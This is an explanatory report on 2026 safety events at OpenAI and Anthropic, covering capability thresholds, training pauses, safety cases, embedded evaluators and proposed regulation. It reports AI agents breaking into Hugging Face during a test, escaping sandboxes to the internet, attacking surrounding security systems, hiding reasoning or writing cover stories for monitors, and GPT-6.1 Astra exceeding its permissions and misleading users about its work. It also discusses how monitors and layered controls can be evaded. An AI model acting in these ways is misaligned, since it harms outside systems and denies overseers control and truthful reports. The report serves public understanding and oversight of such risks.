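| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help with making known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
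| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

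OpenAI promised that if a model reached the Critical level, the company would halt further development until it had specified good enough safeguards. It had not yet specified them when it published the framework, just as Anthropic had left most of ASL-4 for later.

The Safety Advisory Group is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. It approves the scenarios that link each ability to severe harm, and it recommends safeguards. OpenAI's top leadership can reject its advice, so the group can't stop a release or a training run by itself. Only the board can reverse such a rejection.

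OpenAI wrote the framework to prevent severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's SB 53 sets a much lower threshold. A break-in at one company would normally fall far below both, but one break-in changed how OpenAI trains its models more than any threshold did.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. Checks at release came too late to prevent this, because OpenAI had not released the model that caused the harm.

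The framework did require a model at the High level in cybersecurity to have safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment. But a safety test isn't obviously a deployment. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on employees' use of its best models and on its largest training runs, which it considered most dangerous. It did not monitor every test or training run in which a model used tools.

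OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, OpenAI already had adequate protection but had not applied it to the test. Testers often remove safeguards for good reasons, but they then rely on the barriers around the test, which must be strong enough to contain the model.

### The August finding and the first pause

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had Critical hacking ability. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

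OpenAI took these precautions before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold, just as Anthropic had acted under uncertainty with Claude Opus 4. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

It is debatable whether OpenAI did everything the rule required. The framework called for a halt to further development, but work that met the new requirements continued. In OpenAI's defence, the halt was to last only until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and it had not yet confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. But a company can specify a safeguard months before it finishes building it. A rule that kept the halt in place until the safeguards existed and had passed a test would be much harder to satisfy with a written plan alone.

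On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training is risky because the model repeatedly attempts tasks, often running code and using tools. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while staff tested safeguards on smaller runs.

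OpenAI also set stricter conditions for its training and tests:

- Code written by a model must run in a more strongly isolated environment.
- Breaking into one part of the research system should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.
- Automated monitors must watch the model whenever it uses tools in training or testing. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise should pause the work.
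- Researchers need stronger evidence throughout training that the model behaves as intended.

Under the third condition, uncertainty after half an hour is enough to stop the work, which reverses the usual burden of proof. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watched. It also reported delays to its research and wrote that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release.

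Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that the delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. That is plausible if it refers to slowing a model's development, but Anthropic had already withheld Mythos Preview from public release for the same reason in April.

### Astra's release in September

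OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level and that the safeguards were good enough for release.

Tests gave strong evidence of Astra's hacking ability. It got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another assessment, it built an attack that could run commands on the computer itself when a well-protected browser opened a web page.

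The evidence that the safeguards would work was harder to judge. Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful hacking requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The refusal rate alone understates the protection, because real attackers would face separate classifiers and OpenAI could close their accounts.

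OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the kind of behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, though tests can miss rare behaviour. A model that cheats once in 100 attempts has a 5% chance of completing 300 tests without cheating. It is also easier to train a model not to repeat a known failure than to prevent one that nobody has thought of.

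OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and software developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic had kept all of Mythos Preview from the public for months, whereas OpenAI released Astra generally and restricted its most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers. This gave ordinary customers the model's other benefits much sooner, but it relied on safeguards to block access to the dangerous features.

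Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would also prevent defenders from doing some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities. OpenAI also warned that its monitors might interrupt harmless tasks, including some unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, the user could review the action and continue, but a task running through a developer's own software would stop.

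Two days before the launch, OpenAI announced both that it had found Astra to be Critical and that it considered the model safe to release. It had planned to let government agencies and safety organisations test the model, but most outsiders had almost no time to question either conclusion before the launch.

### The second pause

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest training run, a research model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. It had designed its new network to prevent a single breach from giving access to the internet, so the error suggests that it had restarted before it knew how well the controls worked. The pause also suggests that the company now treated such an escape as a reason to stop.

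This time OpenAI tested the barriers by having teams of its own AI agents try to break out of the research environment. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some of them escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated with agents that were supposed to be isolated from them. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses the agents found. One was a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, so the exercise also helped people outside the company.

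The second pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, and OpenAI disclosed the restart about three weeks later. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, had just published weaknesses they had found earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

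A company can pause more easily if it knows its rivals will do the same. The Greek technology site InfoCom reported that OpenAI later described its pause as a competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, and proposed common limits for the industry.

### A safety case before training

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed that developers make their main safety argument earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these documents would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an aspiration and doubted that AI developers could soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

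Applying safety cases to training was not a new idea. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counted training as part of development. But companies had mostly used safety cases to justify releasing products. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan still tie the safety case to deployment in a given context, which for a training run is the developer's own computers.

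The argument is harder to make at this stage because the finished model doesn't exist yet. Staff can't rule out dangerous abilities that the model may acquire later in training, and its good behaviour so far may not last. They therefore have to rely more on the barriers around the model and recheck the argument as training continues.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the precautions OpenAI suggests. Developers would remove training tasks that reward cheating and penalise models that try to exploit their test environment. They would use partly trained versions of the model to attack their own sandboxes, and keep records of its actions that nobody can alter. They would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which they would not proceed further.

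Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI also recommends hiding this reasoning from the automated graders that score a model in training. If graders lowered a model's score for writing that it planned to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without writing it down, and the monitors would lose their best evidence.

The argument depends on whether the layers of protection fail independently. Suppose that a model tries to escape 100 times in a training run, that the sandbox stops 99% of attempts, and that monitors catch 95% of all attempts. On average, one attempt per run gets out of the sandbox. If the layers fail independently, the monitors miss an escape about once in 20 runs. But if the skill that gets a model out of the sandbox also lets it evade the monitors every time, they miss an average of one escape per run.

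The evidence is mixed on whether the safety layers fail independently. OpenAI's agents found ways to reach the internet, but none they could easily use while hiding from the monitors. However, METR and Redwood reported a weakness that made hiding possible in at least some parts of the company's systems. A safety case that multiplies the layers' failure rates should therefore include evidence that they fail independently.

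In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that they had slowed its releases. The company still writes each case and decides whether it is good enough, so its leaders are judging their own work. But safety cases require them to make that judgement before the danger exists.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on the same day that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, handled complex jobs by itself and was less likely to give up early, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*.

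But GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two kinds of test, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. In tests of whether it stayed within the task it had permission to do, the model sometimes carried on without checking with the user, and used outside tools and services when this could be risky. In tests of whether it reported its work honestly, it sometimes misled users about what it had done. OpenAI's public explanation of the decision includes neither the scores nor the pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether the model failed narrowly or badly.

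Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (quoted in Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The new model had become more persistent, which helps with difficult tasks but can also lead a model to go beyond what its instructions allow.

Suppose a user asks an agent to finish a sales report, but the agent cannot access one of the databases. A lazy model gives up. A good one looks for the figures somewhere it is allowed to look, or asks for access. An overly persistent one finds a colleague's password in an old file and uses it. The last two both keep working despite the obstacle, so training that rewards persistence can easily encourage both.

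A hypothetical scoring rule shows how this could also lead to dishonest reports. Suppose a model can finish a task only by breaking a limit. It gets 1 point if it does so unnoticed, loses half a point if a grader notices, and gets nothing if it stops to ask. Graders notice every breach the model admits but only half of those it hides. Hiding a breach then earns 0.25 points on average (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5), while admitting one loses half a point, so training would favour a model that breaks the limit and lies about it. With a penalty of more than 1 point, asking would be the best choice, but if graders also penalised harmless initiative, the model might become lazy again. OpenAI was still investigating what had actually gone wrong.

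Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Associated Press) that OpenAI acted on concerns raised by its own researchers. Jain defended the decision in public, but OpenAI's leadership had the final authority over releases and could have accepted the remaining risk. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025, OpenAI had promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and this decision is the clearest case so far of the company keeping that promise.

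The timing also made that promise relatively easy to keep. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers already had a strong new model. OpenAI's training was on hold, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Launching a model with a record of exceeding its authority would have been embarrassing. The decision may still have been sincere, but these circumstances make it weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a rival were ahead and there were no public scrutiny.

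OpenAI still hopes to use the same base model, the version from before most of the behavioural training, for later models in the GPT-6 series.

### Is the larger risk inside the company?

Jain said that OpenAI has a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. There are good reasons to set that bar higher than the one for internal use. Employees know that an experimental model may misbehave, and the company can watch what it does and cut off its access. Customers connect a model to computers that OpenAI doesn't control, they may trust its account of what it has done, and some of them are criminals.

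The number of tasks also matters. If a model seriously exceeds its instructions once in 100,000 tasks, employees who give it 20,000 tasks a day will see this about every five days, while customers who give it 50 million will see it 500 times a day.

Critics can reply that a lower bar inside the company leaves the larger risk there. The events of 2026 considerably support this argument. The Hugging Face breach and the September escape both involved models in OpenAI's own research systems, and by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. When California sued OpenAI in November, the Attorney General made the claim, not yet tested in court, that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

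OpenAI's written rules also covered internal use less fully. The company wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its duties in California and the EU. The framework's process for assessing the most serious risks covers externally deployed models, but covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. The September guidelines on safety cases cover reinforcement learning but not employees' use of the model, so there was a risk that neither document would cover internal deployment.

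Still, the number of known incidents doesn't show which risk is larger. OpenAI has searched its own records for misbehaviour since July, while much of the harm its customers suffer or cause may never be discovered. Internal controls also do little to reduce the risk that a stranger will use the model to attack a hospital or make a weapon. For that kind of misuse, release remains the more dangerous step unless somebody steals the weights first.

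The critics have a stronger case about harm that a model causes without anyone asking for it. A lower standard of behaviour inside the company is reasonable only if the barriers there are strong enough to compensate. In September, OpenAI's own agents showed that its barriers were too weak. A model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which exceeds its permissions and misreports its actions, is also the kind most likely to find another gap in those barriers and not report it. Cancelling the launch protected customers from that model but did not by itself protect anyone from its use inside OpenAI.

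OpenAI has since narrowed the gap. By November it was monitoring its models' internal use and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. On 16 November it signed agreements for four outside groups (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) to examine training and internal use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo's team of six will spend four months checking, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert OpenAI's safeguards during internal use.

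These assessors have less freedom than Sam Altman promised in September, when he said they would have access like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence.

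A better rule would depend on what a model can reach rather than on who is using it. A model in a sealed environment could be held to a lower standard of behaviour than a released one, provided that outsiders had tested the environment by trying to breach it. Once employees connect the model to the internet or to important systems, it should have to pass the same tests of honesty and obedience as a model for customers. Under that rule, OpenAI could have kept GPT-6.1 Astra in the laboratory for study, but its staff could not have used the model for ordinary work because it had failed those tests.

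## Staff dissent at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, and the companies' answers

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, but by November 2026 some people at OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing that the companies should stop training new models altogether. On 30 November, both chief executives published essays calling for limits on AI development, and Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model. Anthropic had decided on the delay before most of the public protest, so most of that protest could not have influenced the decision.

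### Resignations, a protest and an anonymous warning

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February. In a letter posted on X, he wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He also wrote that he had often seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it is to let values govern actions. He made no specific request of Anthropic, such as holding back a model or changing a rule.

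Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, which probably cost him money. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

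*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, relied on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models, which had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Several employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

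The sources disagreed about what to do:

- Some thought researchers could still find a way to control the models.
- Others thought the companies should stop training new ones entirely.
- Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies and give outsiders only narrower products, for example in science and mathematics.

Anthropic's spokesperson had a good answer to the last idea: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI, for example, had not released the model that broke into Hugging Face. Business Today's *Stop training new models* adds that researchers see risks in testing and using such models internally.

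Outsiders can check very little of this. Mills does not name the employees, identify the models they fear or give any test results. The sources also include people outside the companies, and it is unclear how many hold each view. The number of sources makes it unlikely that one person invented the worry, but it doesn't show how common the worry is. If the two companies employed 10,000 people between them and only 1% were alarmed, a reporter looking for worried staff could still find two dozen among those 100.

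Published tests of a released model, less powerful than the ones that worried Mills's sources, give some support to both sides. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks were impossible to solve without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But suspicion of being tested appeared more often in its output than in that of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

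Two Democratic politicians reacted quickly. Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until next year to act, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Staff had reason to remain anonymous, since California's law does not explicitly protect people who go to the press. Anonymity also made it easier for the companies to answer the warning in general terms. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, but neither directly answered the charge about profit.

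### What Anthropic delayed

In Amodei's essay of 30 November, he described several restrictions that are easy to confuse.

| Measure | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay of at least six weeks | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model, which moves from November to January | Other research, and sales of existing models |
| Hold on general release | The launch of some new frontier models | Testing and work on safeguards |
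| Limited internal deployment | Full use of one frontier model by employees | Restricted use while staff strengthen monitoring |
| 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | Safety, security and alignment work |

In pretraining, the first main stage of training, a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. The company wanted the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably it follows people's intentions and values. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models.

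The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That figure means little without knowing how serious the issues were, because a missing software update and a flaw that exposes the model's weights could each count as one. The new computing systems Anthropic is building to protect the weights may matter more. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentions these systems and notes that Anthropic kept releasing models in the months before the announcement.

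Amodei did not say which models the hold on release covers, but it most likely covers finished or nearly finished models that are more capable than Claude Fable 5.2. His reason for the hold was that Anthropic's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The hold can't have stopped Fable 5.2 itself, which Anthropic made available to all users on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It also can't cover the model delayed until January, because Anthropic hasn't trained that model yet. CyberScoop describes the six weeks as a delay to release, but they apply to training. Amodei gave no date for the end of the hold on release.

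Fable 5.2's classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1's. Anthropic claims they are just as robust, and if so, honest users gained without any loss of safety. This is consistent with the hold, because a jailbreak that does little harm with one model may be dangerous with a stronger one. But Anthropic has not published the standard its classifiers must meet, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether it ends the hold because the classifiers improved or because of a rival's launch.

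### The 14-day wait

The wait addresses the problem the protesters raised. If each new model immediately helps build the next, each generation may arrive sooner than the last, leaving people less and less time to study a model before it shapes its successor. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

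A fixed wait has more effect as development gets faster. Suppose each generation takes 90 days to build, and work on the next can't start until the wait is over. A 14-day wait would reduce the number of generations from about 4.1 a year to 3.5. If each generation took only 30 days, the same wait would reduce the number from about 12 to 8. Even if AI could build its successor instantly, a company that followed the rule could complete at most 26 generations a year. With a 75-day wait, the midpoint of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require, it would complete fewer than five.

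A company improves its models in many small steps. Anthropic applies the rule to newly trained models that advance the frontier, so it has to decide which improvements count as advances. It also has to separate research that makes models safer from research that makes them more capable, though a better way to train a model to follow instructions could easily do both.

### Evaluators inside the company

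In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up, partly because progress had accelerated sharply since the summer. He proposed three steps: placing evaluators inside companies, having democratic governments and industry act together to control the pace, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

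An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's embedded evaluators include METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. METR's researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

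Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives METR's range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, with about 80% of it probably due to Anthropic's use of AI. A year's progress would take six months at twice the old pace, about nine months at 1.3 times, and four months at 3 times. That is a large difference for anyone setting the length of a waiting period. METR also found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret, and most of the gain came from AI helping researchers rather than working alone.

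This result was useful even though Anthropic cut some of the evidence before publication, because outsiders previously had to rely on the company's own estimates. TheZvi calls the commitment to embedded evaluators excellent but thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully kept it, because full access is expensive and exposes trade secrets. An evaluator with less access than an employee may miss what employees are worried about. The staff who spoke to Axios described hidden reasoning and failed containment, while METR's published figure is about speed.

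### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

OpenAI answered on 22 November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits to how capable models should become. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, the measure that Connor Leahy used to compare his copy of GPT-2 with the original. Before each word of a text, a model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gives the correct words probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its perplexity is the nth root of 1/(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ).

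For example, if a model gives two correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16 and the model's perplexity is √16, or 4. On average, its uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would bar developers from going below a set level until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The measure is practical because it falls gradually as models improve, whereas an exam can't measure further improvement once a model gets a perfect score. A developer can also calculate perplexity during pretraining, long before the model can use tools or do harm with them.

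Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes two weaknesses that Pachocki has acknowledged. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, partly because models divide text in different ways. If one model predicts whole words with a perplexity of 16, a model that predicts equally well but splits every word into two fragments will have a perplexity of 4 per fragment. The companies would have to convert their figures to a common unit and use the same test text, which none of the models should have seen in training.

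Perplexity also does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model can learn to solve much harder problems by reasoning for longer without getting better at predicting ordinary text. This gap is serious because many of these improvements come from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that Mills's sources blamed for teaching models to cheat. A company could stay within a perplexity limit and put its effort into reinforcement learning instead. OpenAI proposes using other evaluations alongside perplexity, and the strength of the limit would depend largely on those.

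OpenAI promised to publish its perplexity figures over time, although competitors could learn from them. The figures depend on its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on Pachocki's idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that even an AI system with good values could escape human control if it became too much more intelligent than people. They therefore proposed limits that would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards to pass each threshold, the first of which would focus on whether people can still monitor what models do. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it.

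The essay addresses one of the staff's main fears, since a model that hides its reasoning is hard to monitor. But it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman called it a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. A limit that nobody verifies would leave OpenAI as unsure of its rivals' standards as it was during its September pause.

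### Did the dissent cause any of this?

Several of these steps came before events that might seem to have prompted them. Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus of 26 October that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month, so neither the protest on 19 November nor the Axios report five days later could have caused the delay. Pachocki published his proposal two days before the Axios report. METR began its work inside Anthropic on 12 August, a month before Amodei publicly committed to embedded evaluators.

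Employees may still have influenced these decisions before they spoke to reporters. The commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among people he knew at AI companies began to change in June, though this is only his impression. A July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, has nearly the same title as Amodei's September essay, which suggests that the idea was already circulating but not that the letter persuaded him. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". He was quoting Amodei's essay with approval, so the two agreed by then, but outsiders can't tell who had convinced whom.

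Other pressures could have led to the same measures. The Hugging Face breach had embarrassed OpenAI, politicians were calling for regulation, and Democrats had just won the House after a campaign in which many voters turned against AI. Amodei says Anthropic acted proactively.

The content of the measures is also some evidence of the dissent's effect. Staff who wanted to end training got a six-week delay at Anthropic, and the protesters, who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, got a 14-day wait. If the dissent had an effect, it probably strengthened people who already favoured moderate restrictions. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of staff influence, because OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns about that particular model.

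Amodei describes how engineers' values can also influence companies they never work for. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He writes that after a few candidates do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

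This is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. A candidate also gives up much less this way than an employee does by resigning. But the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and the story makes Anthropic look good. TheZvi worries that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for the job, which would mislead rival companies about its importance. Candidates can also put the same pressure on Anthropic, because several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, and candidates who share their views can tell it why they went elsewhere.

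### Five principles for a law

Amodei wrote that the public should not rely on big technology companies to regulate themselves. He proposed a federal law for frontier developers with five elements:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess a new frontier model whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
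- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give them access close to an employee's, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks.
- **A speed limit.** A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop later frontier models, and an agency could extend this.
- **Pacing.** An agency would set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety.

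In June, Amodei had proposed giving the government power over releases. The new plan also covers training and internal use, where the worst incidents of the summer happened. It would let states pass stricter laws and leave companies liable for harm their carelessness causes.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, supports the first three principles and likes the idea of a waiting period. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he disagrees with Amodei mostly about pacing. Amodei prefers safety thresholds to a cap on the computing power used for AI research, because thresholds give a company that wants to continue a reason to make its models safer. Lifland prefers the cap, which is easier to measure but slows careful and careless companies alike. Under Amodei's plan, somebody has to judge whether safeguards are good enough,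 and Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested decisions.

TheZvi doubts that required risk reports would restrain a company determined to follow only the letter of the law, and he cites Anthropic's separate framework for its legal duties as an example. Tests have the same weakness if a bad result has no consequences.

Anthropic's commitment to such a law is less certain because of a draft bill it had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the version that leaked in October would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It would also have overridden some state rules. An Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would change the wording on state laws, and Amodei's essay is much stricter than the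 draft. A bill based on the essay would be better evidence of what Anthropic wants than either the essay or the draft.

### Can anyone check the pause?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see when it starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough. The author still believes that something in the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits.

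The prospectus is reasonable evidence that Anthropic delayed the run, but not that the run would otherwise have been ready in November or that the delay improved safety. The 14-day wait is harder to check, because employees could break it in small ways without changing any public date. Embedded evaluators could solve much of this if Anthropic gave them the planned date of each training run in advance and a log of every research job that uses a new model, and let them report whether the company kept to the rule. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety research, but Tech Trenches found no commitment to have anyone check the 14-day wait.

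### Did the timing serve the stock market listing?

Tech Trenches also finds the timing suspicious. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading, and publicised the training delay 11 days afterwards. It released the models it could sell that quarter on time and delayed one that could not have earned anything for months. The shares rose 15.9% on 30 November.

The rise in the share price is weak evidence that Anthropic used the delay to attract investors. An important stock index was adding Anthropic that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares, and Tech Trenches admits it can't tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. Anthropic had also already sold $81 billion of shares, so the essay couldn't have increased the price it received for them. The company could have publicised the delay to investors before that sale, but instead listed it among the risks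 to its business. The stronger point is that the market did not treat the six-week delay as a serious loss, which makes the delay weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept an expensive precaution.

### Are the measures too weak?

Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. By those figures, Anthropic gave up between 12% and 23% of the American lead. But other research continues while pretraining is delayed, and researchers can use what they learn to improve the model when training begins.

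Lifland's forecasting model therefore gives a much smaller effect on how soon dangerous abilities arrive:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

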